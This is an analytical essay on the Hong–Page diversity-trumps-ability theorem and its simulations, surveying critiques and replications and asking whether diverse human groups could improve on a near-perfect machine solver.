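### The algorithm that checks every point

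In her criticism of a computer simulation that Hong and Page published alongside the theorem, Thompson describes a perfect solver that needs no intelligence. The simulation arranges 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent is a list of three different step lengths, with a maximum of 12 in one version and 20 in another. The agent tries its step lengths in turn, moves whenever a step would reach a higher value, and stops when none of the three would.

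Over 50 trials, teams of ten random agents averaged 94.5 in the first version and 96.1 in the second, while teams of the ten best agents averaged 92.6 and 93.5. Thompson calls the agents' method "odd and inefficient". She writes that the best algorithm for this problem "simply checks the value of the function V at every point". It would score about 99.95 on average, the expected maximum of 2,000 random values in that range.

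Thompson says that this algorithm beats any combination of other algorithms "unless they collectively also always return x*". Her exception is the tie described above, and the simulated agents almost never achieve it. From the second-highest point on the circle, an agent can move only to the highest, so it gets stuck unless one of its three steps lands exactly there. In the version with longer steps, the highest point must be between 1 and 20 places ahead. It could be in any of 1,999 places, so the chance of this is about 1%. The other 99% of the time, all 6,840 possible agents get stuck at the second-highest point.

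That pool contains every agent the rules allow, yet all of them can get stuck on the same suboptimal answer. The diversity condition therefore fails in the simulation, but the random teams still beat the teams of the best agents. So Page is right that a random team can win without some of his conditions. The difficulty condition is still necessary, because no team can beat a perfect solver.

Hong and Page deliberately exclude the exhaustive algorithm because they want to model problem solvers "of limited ability". Thompson calls the restrictions artificial, but they are reasonable if the agents stand for human beings, who cannot inspect every possible tax code. When the set of solutions is finite, some function always sends every solution to the best one, so no problem is difficult in itself in the theorem's sense. The difficulty condition therefore restricts which agents may join the pool.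 Applying the theorem to a pool that includes a machine assumes that the machine is imperfect, so the theorem cannot be used as evidence that no machine could match the crowd.

### Questions with only two answers

With two options, checking every point takes a single comparison, so an ordinary person can be a perfect solver. The economist John Weymark shows in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold in this case, even when no machine is involved.

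The contradiction follows from four of them. Call the options x* and w, where w is worse.

1. Nobody leaves x*, because the only other option is worse.
2. Solvers can therefore differ only in what they do at w. They either stay there or move to x*.
3. A solver that moves reaches x* from both starting points. It is perfect, so the difficulty condition excludes it.
4. Only solvers that stay at w are left, but the diversity condition requires somebody who can leave.

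A real pool would have to break one of the two conditions. If someone can leave w, that person is as good as S. If no one can, the group stays at w no matter how many people join, and S does better. The group doesn't beat its best member in either case.

The assumptions can all hold with three options, but only if anyone who can move from the second-best option to the best gets stuck at the worst. Moving from the worst straight to the best would make this person perfect, which the difficulty condition forbids. Stopping at the second-best would break the no-second-wind assumption, because a fresh start from there would lead to the best. So anyone who notices that the best option beats the second-best must fail to notice that it beats the worst. That could happen to an explorer who sees only part of the terrain, but it would be strange in a voter with all three options on the ballot.

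Weymark concludes that when there are only two options, the theorem cannot support claims that inclusive deliberation makes better decisions. Two-option decisions are common in politics and include most referendums, the ratification of treaties and the final vote on a bill. In an earlier version of his paper, he points out that deliberative assemblies often consider only two options.

Voters disagree about such questions because some want different outcomes and others are unsure which option would work better. Hong and Page's solvers all want the same thing and never mistake a worse option for a better one. The Condorcet jury theorem allows for mistakes by giving each voter a probability of being right, so it suits a yes-or-no vote much better.

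Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, extends the jury theorem to ask when a more diverse electorate beats a more competent one. His voters sometimes follow an opinion leader instead of their own judgement, and an electorate is more diverse when they do so less often. Competence is the probability that a voter using their own judgement approves the correct option, minus the probability that they approve a wrong one. Suppose this difference is 40 percentage points and voters follow the leader 10% of the time. By Karge's formula, lowering the 10% to about 3.6% helps as much as raising competence from 40 to 50 points. However, he compares the success rates that the model guarantees in the worst case, and the electorate with the better guarantee may not be right more often in practice.

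A perfect solver would beat any finite jury of fallible, independent voters, because such a jury is never certain to be right. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, studies the discussion that precedes voting. He found a gap in earlier work on how diversity trades off against expertise in two-option problems. His model treats deliberation as an exchange of evidence, some of it misleading, so discussion can lead people to the wrong answer, a possibility that Hong and Page's assumptions rule out.

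Landemore (2009) had an answer to the two-option problem several years before Weymark raised it. In *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, she imagines friends lost in a forest who talk and agree to keep walking together. Some want to go north and others north-west, so they vote. She argues that deliberation is for solving problems and majority rule is for predicting which of the remaining options will turn out best. Discussion before the vote may be what reduces a problem to two options. If so, the set X contains every option that might have reached the ballot, and the theorem applies to the discussion that decides which ones do.

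Goodin argues in *The epistemic benefits of deliberative democracy* that voters can choose the right answer only if it is on the agenda, and that they may overlook it if the agenda is too crowded. He proposes deliberating in two stages, first to add options and then to narrow them down.

This is a good reply to Weymark, but it shifts the theorem's support from voters to the people who set the agenda. In most referendums, a government or parliament writes the question, and millions of citizens only answer it. Goodin's main example is ExComm, the small group that secretly advised President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It may show that discussion improves an agenda, but it hardly supports including everyone. For the theorem to support democracy, ordinary citizens would have to help propose the options, as the residents of Wooster Square did when they suggested solar lamps.

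A perfect solver would be most useful at this earlier stage, because it would put x* on the agenda at once. Under the theorem's assumptions, all solvers rank solutions alike and x* comes first, so everyone would then vote for it. Within the model, S could therefore get x* adopted by proposing it, without needing the power to rule.

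## A solver that almost always finds the best answer

The difficulty condition requires only that each solver fail to reach x* from at least one starting point. A perfect solver violates it, but a machine that reached x* from 999,999 of a million starting points would meet it, as does φ2, which reaches d only when it starts there. The theorem can therefore apply to a near-perfect solver.

Suppose a machine, T, replaces φ1 in the four-solution example. T goes straight to d from a and c, but stays at b if it starts there.

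| Start | Value | T stops at | φ2 stops at | φ3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | d | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| **Average value** | | 14/16 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

T's only failure has to take this form, because a solver with one failing start must get stuck at that start. If T went from b to some other wrong answer, then by the no-second-wind assumption it would also stay at that answer whenever it started there, which would be a second failure.

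All ten assumptions hold for this pool. T fails to reach d from b, no other solver matches T's average, and at every point other than d, at least one solver can move on. T can leave both a and c, so the pool needs φ2 only at b. The fewer places a machine gets stuck, the more easily a pool that contains it meets the diversity condition.

Without φ2 in the pool, however, T and φ3 would both be stuck at b, and no group could beat T. Any group's search from b would end there, and T already reaches d from every other starting point.

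### People with the machine and people without it

| Group | Shared stuck points | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of copies of T | b, d | 14/16 |
| φ2 and φ3 | c, d | 13/16 |
| T and φ2 | d | 1 |
| T, φ2 and φ3 | d | 1 |

The theorem's group of the best solvers contains only copies of T and averages 14/16. A random group that includes T and φ2 averages 1, because φ2 can move from b to c and T can then move from c to d. If the three solvers are equally likely to be drawn, ten random draws nearly always include both, so the random group usually scores higher.

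The random group wins because it includes T. Without T, φ2 and φ3 average 13/16, less than T averages alone, since both get stuck at c. A random group of ten misses T about 1.7% of the time, and then it loses. So the theorem supports giving T a helper rather than more copies of itself, but it gives no reason to prefer the two people to the machine.

A different pair of people, φ1 and φ2, does not need T, because together they always reach d. They beat T by 2/16, although each is less able than T. The pool of φ1, φ2 and T also satisfies all ten assumptions, so the theorem's conclusion is the same for both pools. Finding out whether people need the machine requires removing it from the pool and checking whether the remaining people still meet the diversity condition.

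People who fail that test may still beat T, though they could never beat a perfect solver. Suppose a group of people reached d from every start except c, where they all got stuck. They would average 15/16 and beat T, because their failure falls 1/4 short of the best value while T's falls 1/2 short. But a machine that averaged 0.99999 would lose only to a group that together averaged even more.

### How much a group can add

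Since no group can average more than 1, the most that any group can gain over T is

1 − E(V; T) = Σ ν(x) [1 − V(T(x))],

where the sum runs over the starts from which T fails. Each failure contributes its probability multiplied by its cost. T fails from one start in four and loses 1/2 when it does, so the limit is 1/8, and adding φ2 is enough to gain all of it.

A group has much less room to improve on a near-perfect solver than on a less able one. In one run of the simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, the best single agent averaged 87.3 out of 100, so a team could improve on it by at most 12.7 points. Ten random agents working together improved on it by 7.4. Suppose instead that a machine finds the best solution, worth 1, from 999 of 1,000 equally likely starting points, and stops at a solution worth 0.99 from the other.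 A group could then raise the average by at most 0.01/1,000, or 0.00001.

In both cases, the theorem implies that the random group's performance "exceeds" that of the best solvers, without specifying by how much. It could not guarantee any minimum gain, because one can always make the best solver's failures rarer or less serious without breaking an assumption. As a machine improves, the possible gain shrinks towards zero, but the theorem's conclusion stays the same until the machine never fails.

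Even a gain of 0.00001 can matter. If the distance from 0 to 1 represented a trillion dollars of national income, that gain would be worth $10 million, which might well pay for consulting some people. The possible gain may also be larger, because a machine that fails from only one starting point may fail badly or often. If its search from that point ended at a solution worth nothing, a group could gain up to 0.001, or 100 times the original 0.00001. If half of all searches began there, a group could gain up to 0.005 even if the machine fell only 0.01 short of the best value.

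It also matters whether the machine's failures are spread across problems or concentrated in a few, because the theorem concerns one problem with many starting points. Suppose a machine solved 999 problems in 1,000 from every start, but went wrong on the last one from most starts. No group could beat it on those 999. On the last problem, where the machine would be an ordinary fallible solver, a group might do much better. Averaged over all 1,000 problems, the gain would still be at most 0.001, so it would help to know which problem to give to a group.

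*Ability and Diversity of Skills*, by Geller and Misiurewicz, has a simpler model with the same limit. Each agent has several skills, and its strength in a skill is the probability that it makes progress with that skill on a problem where the skill is useful. A problem is easier when more skills are useful on it. A team of two fails only when both members fail, and all these chances are independent, so the members' failure probabilities multiply. If a machine fails on a problem with probability 0.001 and a person with probability 0.9, the two together fail with probability 0.0009. The person removes a tenth of the machine's failures, and no partner could lower the probability of failure by more than 0.001.

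In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, failure is random, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. A second copy of the machine would cut the probability of failure to one in a million, which makes it a far better partner than the person. In Hong and Page's model, the copy is worthless because failure is systematic and the copy repeats it exactly. A person is most useful to a near-perfect machine when the machine's failures are systematic and the person does not share them.

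Geller and Misiurewicz find that ability and diversity both raise a team's chances of success. In one of their examples, ability matters more on easy problems and diversity matters more on hard ones. They also adapt the model to security, where a team has to stop every line of attack a hacker tries, and find that diversity matters even more there. An opponent who knew T's weakness would make every search start at b, where T fails, so T's success from every other starting point would not help.

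### Who can help

Only a solver that can leave b can help T there, regardless of its overall ability. As with φ1, adding φ2 makes T perfect and adding φ3 changes nothing. φ2 only ever moves from b to c, but that is the move T needs. φ2 doesn't need to find d, because T can get there from c. Similarly, a citizen who doesn't know the right answer might still help a machine by suggesting a slightly better one from which it can resume its search.

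The helper could also be a second machine. If it failed only at c, it would make T perfect too, because each machine could move on from the point where the other got stuck.

Useful helpers may be hard to find. Suppose one person in a million can get T past the point where it is stuck, and a lottery picks people at random. The chance that n draws all miss such a person is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, and it takes about three million draws to bring that down to 5%. The table gives the same calculation for more common helpers, and the chance that a citizens' assembly of 500 would include at least one.

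| Share of people who can help | Draws for a 95% chance of including one | Chance that 500 people include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 39.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.05% |

These figures are for a group that already includes T. In the theorem, the random draw has to produce T as well. If T were also one in a million, the group would need about 3.7 million draws for a 95% chance of including both.

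A defender of democracy could use the table's last row to argue for including everyone. An assembly of 500 would almost certainly have no one who can help, whereas a country of 50 million adults would have about 50 such people. This fits Landemore's view that nobody can tell beforehand where the useful idea will come from. But the argument depends on not knowing where T gets stuck. If T's past mistakes showed a pattern, its operators could look for people who do well on those cases, and a handful might be enough. Including everyone also requires finding one useful suggestion among millions.

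T might not need a helper. It reaches d from any start other than b, even from a, which is worse than b. If T could search from two different starts and keep the better result, it would always end at d. It would then be a perfect solver, and the theorem's conclusion would be false again. The no-second-wind assumption does not prevent this, because it only rules out T getting further by restarting from where it stopped.

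Thompson points out that computer scientists often improve a search by adding randomness, and a simple way to do this is to restart from a new random point. This would help T much more than φ2, which would have to land on d itself. A machine that is only looking for proposals can begin its search anywhere, even when the real problem has a fixed starting point, such as the existing laws from which a government must begin its reforms. So the theorem applies to a near-perfect machine only if the machine cannot, or does not, restart this way.

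### What helpers can cost

A helper that makes no mistakes can still lower T's average by going first. If φ3 starts from a, it moves to b, where T is stuck, and the average drops from 14/16 to 12/16. Letting T go first avoids this loss but does not make φ3 useful.

Mistakes are a greater danger, and the never-worse condition rules them out. Suppose that φ2 still moves from b to c, but also wrongly moves from d to c. T will keep changing c back to d, so the two will never agree. Under Romaniega's rule for disagreements, a reversed change ends the discussion at the solution that stood before it. T and the faulty φ2 then do as follows:

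- From a, T goes to d. Then φ2 proposes c, T reverses the change, and they end at d.
- From b, φ2 moves to c. Then T proposes d, φ2 reverses the change, and they end at c.
- From c, T proposes d, φ2 reverses the change, and they end at c.
- From d, φ2 proposes c, T reverses the change, and they end at d.

The pair averages (1 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 1)/4 = 14/16, the same as T alone. The helper improves the result from b by 1/4, but its mistake from c worsens the result by 1/4, which cancels the gain.

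A machine that is nearly always right is especially exposed to this, because there are so many correct answers to spoil. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, r the share of those errors that helpers repair, and o the share of its correct answers that they overturn. If every change is worth the same amount v, the helpers' net effect is

v [e r − (1 − e) o].

Suppose that T errs on 0.1% of cases, that its helpers repair half of those errors but overturn 0.1% of its correct answers, and that each change raises or lowers the score by 0.5. The repairs raise the average score by 0.00025, and the new errors lower it by almost exactly 0.0005. The helpers therefore lower the average by about 0.00025, even though they leave 99.9% of T's correct answers alone. Even if they repaired every one of T's errors, the gains would only just offset the losses.

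The next table shows how careful helpers must be if they repair half the errors and every change is worth the same. The error rates are again only illustrative.

| Share of cases the machine gets wrong | Correct answers that helpers can overturn before they do net harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,998 |

People who would greatly help an ordinary expert could therefore make a near-perfect machine's results worse. This can change if some errors matter more than others. Suppose each repair gains 1, because T's rare failures are disasters, and each overturned answer loses only 0.1, because the helpers replace the best policy with one almost as good. With the same rates as before, the helpers now add about 0.0004. So a society might reasonably accept some meddling in routine decisions to avoid a few terrible ones.

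### How errors spread through a group

Published simulations have included error-prone teams, but not a near-perfect member. Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, added communication errors to the Hong–Page simulation. Their agents judge solutions correctly but may mishear where a teammate has stopped. In one version, the error grows with the difference between the two agents' search methods. For example, if an agent with step lengths 1, 2 and 3 reports position 2 to an agent with step lengths 10, 1 and 7, the second agent starts from position 4 or 9, depending on how the model measures the difference between them.

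They compared teams of nine random agents with teams of the nine best. In a relay, each member inherits the previous member's error and adds another when passing the search on. When the size of the error depended on how much the agents differed, random teams did worse than expert teams on every landscape tested, from the most rugged to the smoothest. Errors did much less damage in what they call a tournament, where everyone searches from the same point and the whole team then moves to the best solution found, because this adds only one error per round.

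In some versions with random errors, relay teams of random agents did better relative to the experts than they had with perfect communication. Hankins and colleagues found no obvious mechanism for this. They also note that mishearing can help similar experts by moving them off a point where they are all stuck. Mishearing could help T at b in the same way. But T is nearly always right, so nearly all its messages would contain a correct answer, which an error could only make worse.

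If communication is accurate and the team can recognise the best solution it has found, a tournament that includes T never does worse than T alone. The first round's results include T's answer, and the team replaces it only with a better one. This also solves the problem with φ3, because starting from a, the team would choose T's d over φ3's b. Simulations by Holman and colleagues, reviewed by Landemore and Sakai, suggest that tournaments can also use more helpers than relays can. On fairly predictable problems, the best relay teams were 80–90% experts, whereas at least half the members of the best tournament teams were not experts.

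In practice, the team may be unable to recognise the best answer. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. Many political problems are like this. If T recommended an unusual tax reform and could not show people why it was best, they might reject it for something more familiar.

The people who differ most from T may also be the most likely to make mistakes. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) ran three sets of simulations, varying how agents searched for information, how much they had learned, how large the errors in their information were, and the group size. In each set, a change that made individuals less accurate also made the group more diverse. Some of a random group's diversity may therefore consist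 of errors, which help T only when they happen to move it away from b.

A simple precaution would be to let people propose changes to T's answers but not overturn them. If φ2 suggested c when T was stuck at b, T would accept it because c is worth more, and would then go on to d. If the faulty φ2 suggested replacing d with c, T would reject it. The pair would then average 1, and a bad suggestion could at worst waste time. People would have a useful role as advisers, but the machine would make the final decision, which is safe only if it assigns the solutions the same values as they do.

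## What counts as ability in the Hong–Page simulation

In the theorem's proof, the group of the best is one solver copied many times, but in the computer simulation that Hong and Page published with it, the best group consists of ten or twenty different agents. The same number of randomly chosen agents still beats them, a surprising result that the theorem did not prove. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) treats the simulation as the core of Hong and Page's case. But the simulation bears on a superintelligent solver only if its best agents are "able" in the sense that a superintelligence would be.

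### Agents on a ring

The agents search a ring of 2,000 random values, and each has three step lengths of up to 12 or 20. The order of the steps counts, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents in the first version and 6,840 in the second. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Each agent searches from all 2,000 points. Its score is the average value of the points where it stops.
2. The program puts the ten (or twenty) highest scorers in one group and the same number of random agents in another.
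3. Both groups search as relays from all 2,000 points, and the program averages the values they reach.

*Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* illustrates a search with the agent (1, 4, 11) on a smaller ring of 200 points. From point 194, the agent looks one point ahead, at 195. If 195 is no higher, it looks four points ahead, at 198. If 198 is higher, it moves there and looks eleven points ahead, at point 9, because the ring wraps around after 200. It keeps cycling through the three distances until none of them leads to a higher point.

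In one run that Hong and Page call representative, individual scores ranged only from 84.3 to 87.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 on their own, and ten random ones averaged 85.6. Working together, the ten best reached 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. So the best agents were 1.5 points ahead as individuals and 1.5 points behind as a group. The averages over 50 trials were similar:

| Group size | Longest step | Best agents | Random agents |
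|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Hong and Page found the same pattern with rings of 200 to 10,000 points and agents with two to seven steps. Grim and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of nine on 1,000 random landscapes. The random group won on 97.6% of them, by about 2% on average.

The theorem does not explain these results. In the theorem, the random group wins because it always finds the best solution, which the simulated groups can almost never do.

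### Randomness or diversity?

An agent is stuck when none of its three steps leads higher, whatever order it tries them in. The points where a whole group is stuck therefore depend only on which step lengths its members have between them. If they have all twelve, the group is stuck only at points higher than each of the next twelve.

The philosophers Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski report in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (2022) that a random group of ten has all twelve step lengths in nearly half of cases. A direct calculation gives 46%, and another 41% of such groups lack only one step length. A random group of twenty has all twelve about 96% of the time. The random group therefore had few step lengths left to gain, which explains why doubling its size added only 0.2 points in the table, while doubling the best group's size added 1.2.

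The best agents overlap much more. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine top agents had steps of 4 and 12, and several differed only in the order of their three steps. Together they had only five of the twelve step lengths.

Thompson argues that the random group wins because it is random, much as randomness helps algorithms that test whether a number is prime. In her view, Hong and Page noticed that the random group scored higher on a measure they had named "diversity" and then credited diversity with the result. By the same reasoning, one could rename the measure "hostility", since it counts disagreements between agents, and conclude that companies should hire people who dislike each other.

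Thompson also tested whether diversity was responsible. If it were, a group with the greatest possible diversity should beat a random one. She built several such groups of ten, and all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Her test depends on how Hong and Page measure diversity. They count the positions in which two agents' lists differ, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are maximally diverse, even though they use the same steps and get stuck at the same points. The ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), and so on up to (10, 1, 2) would also be maximally diverse by this measure. But they would use only ten of the twenty step lengths in the larger version of the simulation, whereas ten random agents use about sixteen on average.

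The philosopher Daniel Singer made this reply in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. He proposed measuring diversity by coverage, the share of all possible step lengths that at least one group member has. As Landemore and Sakai report, he found that some groups with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure had only about 60% of the step lengths. Coverage explained the random groups' success much better than that measure did, and groups with high enough coverage beat random ones. In the online supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, groups of nine built to repeat as few step lengths as possible also beat random groups on every kind of landscape tested.

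Thompson's own data fit this explanation. She lists the ten best agents and ten random agents from one run with steps of up to 20. On Hong and Page's measure of diversity, the two groups have similar totals, 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. But the best agents have only ten different step lengths between them, while the random agents have nineteen. Thompson was right that Hong and Page's measure does not account for their result, but diversity in Singer's sense does, and choosing agents at random is an easy way to get it.

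### The best agents are the luckiest

The random group does well because of its coverage, but this leaves open whether the other group consists of experts. The evidence suggests that it does not.

Each point on Hong and Page's landscape has a random value, independent of its neighbours' values. A step of 4 may happen to lead from many low points to high ones on one landscape, but there is no reason for it to do so on the next. On Grim and colleagues' first landscape, all nine top agents used steps of 4 and 12, but none of the top nine on the second or third used either. Over 100 random landscapes, between 20% and 30% of the top agents used each step length, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

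In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues cut the ring in half to test whether some agents were really better than others. If they were, those that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. But an agent's score on one half explained only 1% of the variation in scores on the other.

Holman and colleagues compare these agents with wine judges at the California State Fair, whom Robert Hodgson tested by serving them the same wine several times. Only about one judge in ten rated it consistently, and those who did so one year were no more likely than the others to do so the next, so a prize for the most consistent judge would have rewarded luck. Landemore and Sakai give an example from finance, where people pay asset managers 1 to 2% of their wealth for apparent skill, although the managers do not beat an index fund in the long run.

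We normally expect an expert to do well on new problems in the same field. None of Hong and Page's agents is an expert in this sense, because the landscape is random. If the ten best agents moved to a new landscape, they would probably score no higher individually than ten random ones, but they would still share many of the same steps. The random group in the simulation therefore beats a group that tries fewer different steps and whose members have only a small advantage, specific to that landscape. This supports choosing for variety when test scores are mostly luck, but it is much weaker evidence against choosing people or machines that do well on one problem after another.

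### Smoother landscapes

To allow for expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscape by giving random heights to only some of the points and joining those points with straight slopes. The smoothing factor is the average distance between those points, and a factor of 0 leaves the landscape unchanged.

Some steps are useful on almost any smooth landscape. A step of 1 can climb any slope, and a step of 12, the longest available, gives the best chance of crossing a valley. At a smoothing factor of 5, 99.5% of the top agents had a step of 1, and the same share had a step of 12. An agent with both will probably do well on the next landscape too.

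Holman and colleagues repeated their test on these landscapes and compared relay groups of nine, with steps of up to 12:

| Smoothing factor | Variation in one half explained by scores on the other | Group with the higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Random |
| 1 | about 60% | Random |
| 2 | 86% | Random |
| 3 | 90% | Random |
| 4 | 92% | About equal |
| 5 to 20 | 85–92% | Best |

Grim and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity wins only where it is doubtful that the best agents are experts, but the table does not quite support that. At smoothing factors of 1 to 3, ability already carries over well, yet random groups still win. At a factor of 2, all the top agents had a step of 1, so even real experts can lose when they are too similar.

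The experts' advantage on smoother landscapes is also small. At a smoothing factor of 6, the best group averaged 0.760 and the random group 0.756, on a scale from 0 to 1. Smoothing makes a landscape more predictable, but it also creates valleys too wide for a step of 12 to cross, so both scores are well below the 0.93 and 0.95 that such groups reach on random landscapes.

The result also depends on the longest step allowed and the size of the group. At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups lose when the longest step is 12 but win when it is 24. Grim and colleagues suggest a rough rule that random groups win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. A longer maximum gives agents more step lengths to choose from, and the best agents leave more of them unused because they all favour the same few. In groups of three, the best agents win under most settings because three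 random agents have too few step lengths between them.

In *Groups of diverse problem-solvers outperform groups of highest-ability problem-solvers*, Wallrich (2022) repeated both Hong and Page's experiment and Grim and colleagues' extension. He reproduced the main findings but judged the diversity result to be less limited than Grim and colleagues had suggested.

### Taking turns or searching together

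Hong and Page wrote that it made no apparent difference whether agents took turns (a relay) or all searched at once (a tournament). That seems right for random landscapes but not for smoother ones. Random groups win in tournaments under many settings where they would lose in relays. The points where every member of a group is stuck are the same either way, so the procedure affects only which of those points the group reaches.

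In *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020) found, both in experiments with people and in simulations, that chains of at least three members did better than equally large groups of independent solvers on smooth landscapes and worse on rugged ones. So the best way to organise a group may depend on the problem, even when the choice isn't between experts and amateurs.

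Mixed groups often do best. The best relay groups have more experts than the best tournament groups. In the supplement's tournaments, a group of nine top agents came last or close to last on almost every landscape. Every mixture of top and random agents beat both nine top agents and nine random ones.

Holman and colleagues found that, on the original random landscape, relay groups with up to three top agents did about as well as entirely random groups, and each additional top agent made the group worse. The group with the greatest coverage did best. But on most of the smoother landscapes, even that group did worse than any group with at least one expert.

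These results support including some non-experts, but not leaving out the experts, which "diversity trumps ability" might seem to recommend.

### Stairways and strings

Reijula and Kuorikoski took a different approach to adding a pattern that able agents could exploit. They kept the random landscape but added a "stairway", a series of rising values spaced so that an agent can climb it only with certain step lengths. One stairway, for example, requires steps of 5 and 12. The number of different step lengths a stairway requires measures its complexity.

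Groups of the best agents did better than random groups when groups were small and the stairway required few step lengths. Random groups did slightly better when groups were large and the stairway required many step lengths. When the stairway required three step lengths, the best agents led in small groups, but their lead disappeared once groups had more than ten members.

Each agent has exactly three step lengths, so one agent may be able to climb a stairway that requires three or fewer, but no single agent can climb one that requires six. In this model, diversity becomes more valuable as the problem requires more step lengths than one agent has. An agent with more step lengths could climb more complex stairways alone, so the point at which a group becomes necessary depends on how capable its members are.

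Reijula and Kuorikoski also returned to Hong and Page's 2001 model, which represents a problem as a string of yes-or-no decisions. Each agent has a few rules for flipping digits. The rule 001, for instance, flips the last digit of 101 and gives 100. The agent keeps the new string if it has a higher value.

Reijula and Kuorikoski found no systematic difference between random groups and groups of the best agents when searches began from random starting points and applied the rules in varying order. When every search began from the same string and applied the rules in the same order, the groups of the best agents did better, presumably because their members had earned their scores under the same conditions.

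Reijula and Kuorikoski suggest that diversity failed to help because flipping the same digits twice restores them. An agent with four rules can therefore reach at most 2⁴ = 16 strings, however many times it applies them, whereas an agent on the ring can keep moving to new places. This explains the limits of single agents better than those of groups, because each new rule that is not a combination of the others doubles the number of strings a group can reach. Whatever the reason, the advantage of random groups does not appear in every model of a random landscape. Reijula and Kuorikoski still think diversity probably helps real groups, but they do not think Hong and Page's models show when it beats ability.

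### What the studies agree on

The simulation has so many versions that one could support almost any view by choosing the right settings. Landemore and Sakai's 2024 review tries to avoid this by considering the studies together. They collected 2,662 records that cited Hong and Page's paper or Page's book, and ended with 11 core studies, including the original. Eight are simulations and three are mathematical critiques, among them Thompson's and Romaniega's.

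Their main finding is that diversity wins on unpredictable problems and ability wins on predictable ones, where "predictable" means that the landscape is smooth or has some other regular structure. The procedure matters most in between:

| Predictability of the problem | Relay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Random groups win | Random groups win |
| Moderate | No difference, or the best slightly ahead | Random groups slightly ahead, or mixed results |
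| High | The best win, sometimes narrowly | No difference, or the best win |

This is a considerable concession from Landemore, who had used Hong and Page to argue that the many would outperform experts on most political questions. She and Sakai now think both sides of the debate may be partly right, with citizens better on uncertain questions and experts better on predictable ones.

The agreement among the eight simulation studies is less impressive than their number might suggest. According to the review's notes, five use Singer's version of the ring or build on it, two more are by Reijula and Kuorikoski, and the eighth is the original. Several groups have therefore reproduced the result, but mostly on the same ring with the same kind of agent. One of the eight also includes the string model, in which random groups had no advantage. The review shows that the result is reliable in the ring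 simulation, but Landemore and Sakai acknowledge that they have not tested whether the simulation applies to the real world.

### An agent that is good at everything

A superintelligent solver's ability would, by definition, carry over from one problem to the next. The best agents in Hong and Page's simulation lack such ability, so their defeat is no evidence that a random group of people would beat a superintelligence. Similarly, if last year's luckiest investor fails to beat the market this year, that doesn't show that nobody can beat it.

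The versions with smoother landscapes are closer to the case of a near-perfect solver, but their experts are only slightly better than the other agents. Like the others, each expert has three steps, none longer than the common maximum. In the supplement, a single top agent nearly always does far worse than any group of nine. The one reported exception is in relays with steps of up to 24 and a smoothing factor between 20 and 30, where the best agent working alone beats nine random agents. So even within these limits, one solver can sometimes outperform a diverse group if the landscape is regular enough.

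Holman and colleagues note that some agents could also be given more steps than others. They cite Page's remark that people with high IQ scores probably have more mental tools. None of the results above come from a simulation with such agents, but we can work out part of what would happen.

Suppose an agent, U, has all twelve step lengths. It can get stuck only where all 1,320 ordinary agents are also stuck, so adding any group of them after U stops would not improve the result. U should score close to 94.7 on a random landscape, because Hong and Page's random groups of twenty averaged that score and nearly always had all twelve step lengths too. The best ordinary agent in their representative run scored 87.3.

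U's lead would carry over to every other random landscape. Holman and colleagues are right that these landscapes have no experts as long as all the agents have the same number of steps, but U does well without finding any pattern, simply by checking more points. Random groups of ordinary agents can match U because together they check the same points. They could not match an agent with every step length up to 24, which could leave many of the points where they are all stuck. (Thompson's exhaustive algorithm is the extreme case.)

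The simulation therefore leaves open two ways for a superintelligence to be better than people. It might check more solutions, as U does, or it might understand the problem better and so know where to look.

### Predictable to whom?

Understanding a problem can change the landscape a solver searches. In Page's terms, a solver's perspective determines which solutions are next to each other, and a poor perspective makes the landscape rugged. Holman and colleagues therefore interpret Hong and Page's random ring as a problem that none of the agents understands.

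Suppose we rearranged the same 2,000 solutions from the lowest value to the highest. Any agent with a step of 1 could then climb to the best solution from every starting point, which would make it a perfect solver, even though the problem and the values would be the same. Nobody could arrange the solutions perfectly without already knowing their values, but a solver that understood part of the problem could put many good solutions near one another and make the search easier.

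A landscape that looks random may also have a hidden order. Thompson used a random number generator to create the values for her replication. Computers usually produce such numbers with a fixed formula, so a solver that worked out the formula and its starting number could calculate where the highest point was. The agents on the ring would still have to search the landscape as if it were random.

Landemore and Sakai's rule is incomplete because a problem that is unpredictable to people might be predictable to a more capable mind. In Hong and Page's main experiment, all the agents see the solutions in the same order, and smoothing changes the landscape for every agent at once. These experiments therefore do not test what happens when one solver finds a pattern in a landscape that looks random to the others. If people found a problem unpredictable, a random group of them might still beat the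 people with the highest scores, but the group could lose to a machine that had found the pattern.

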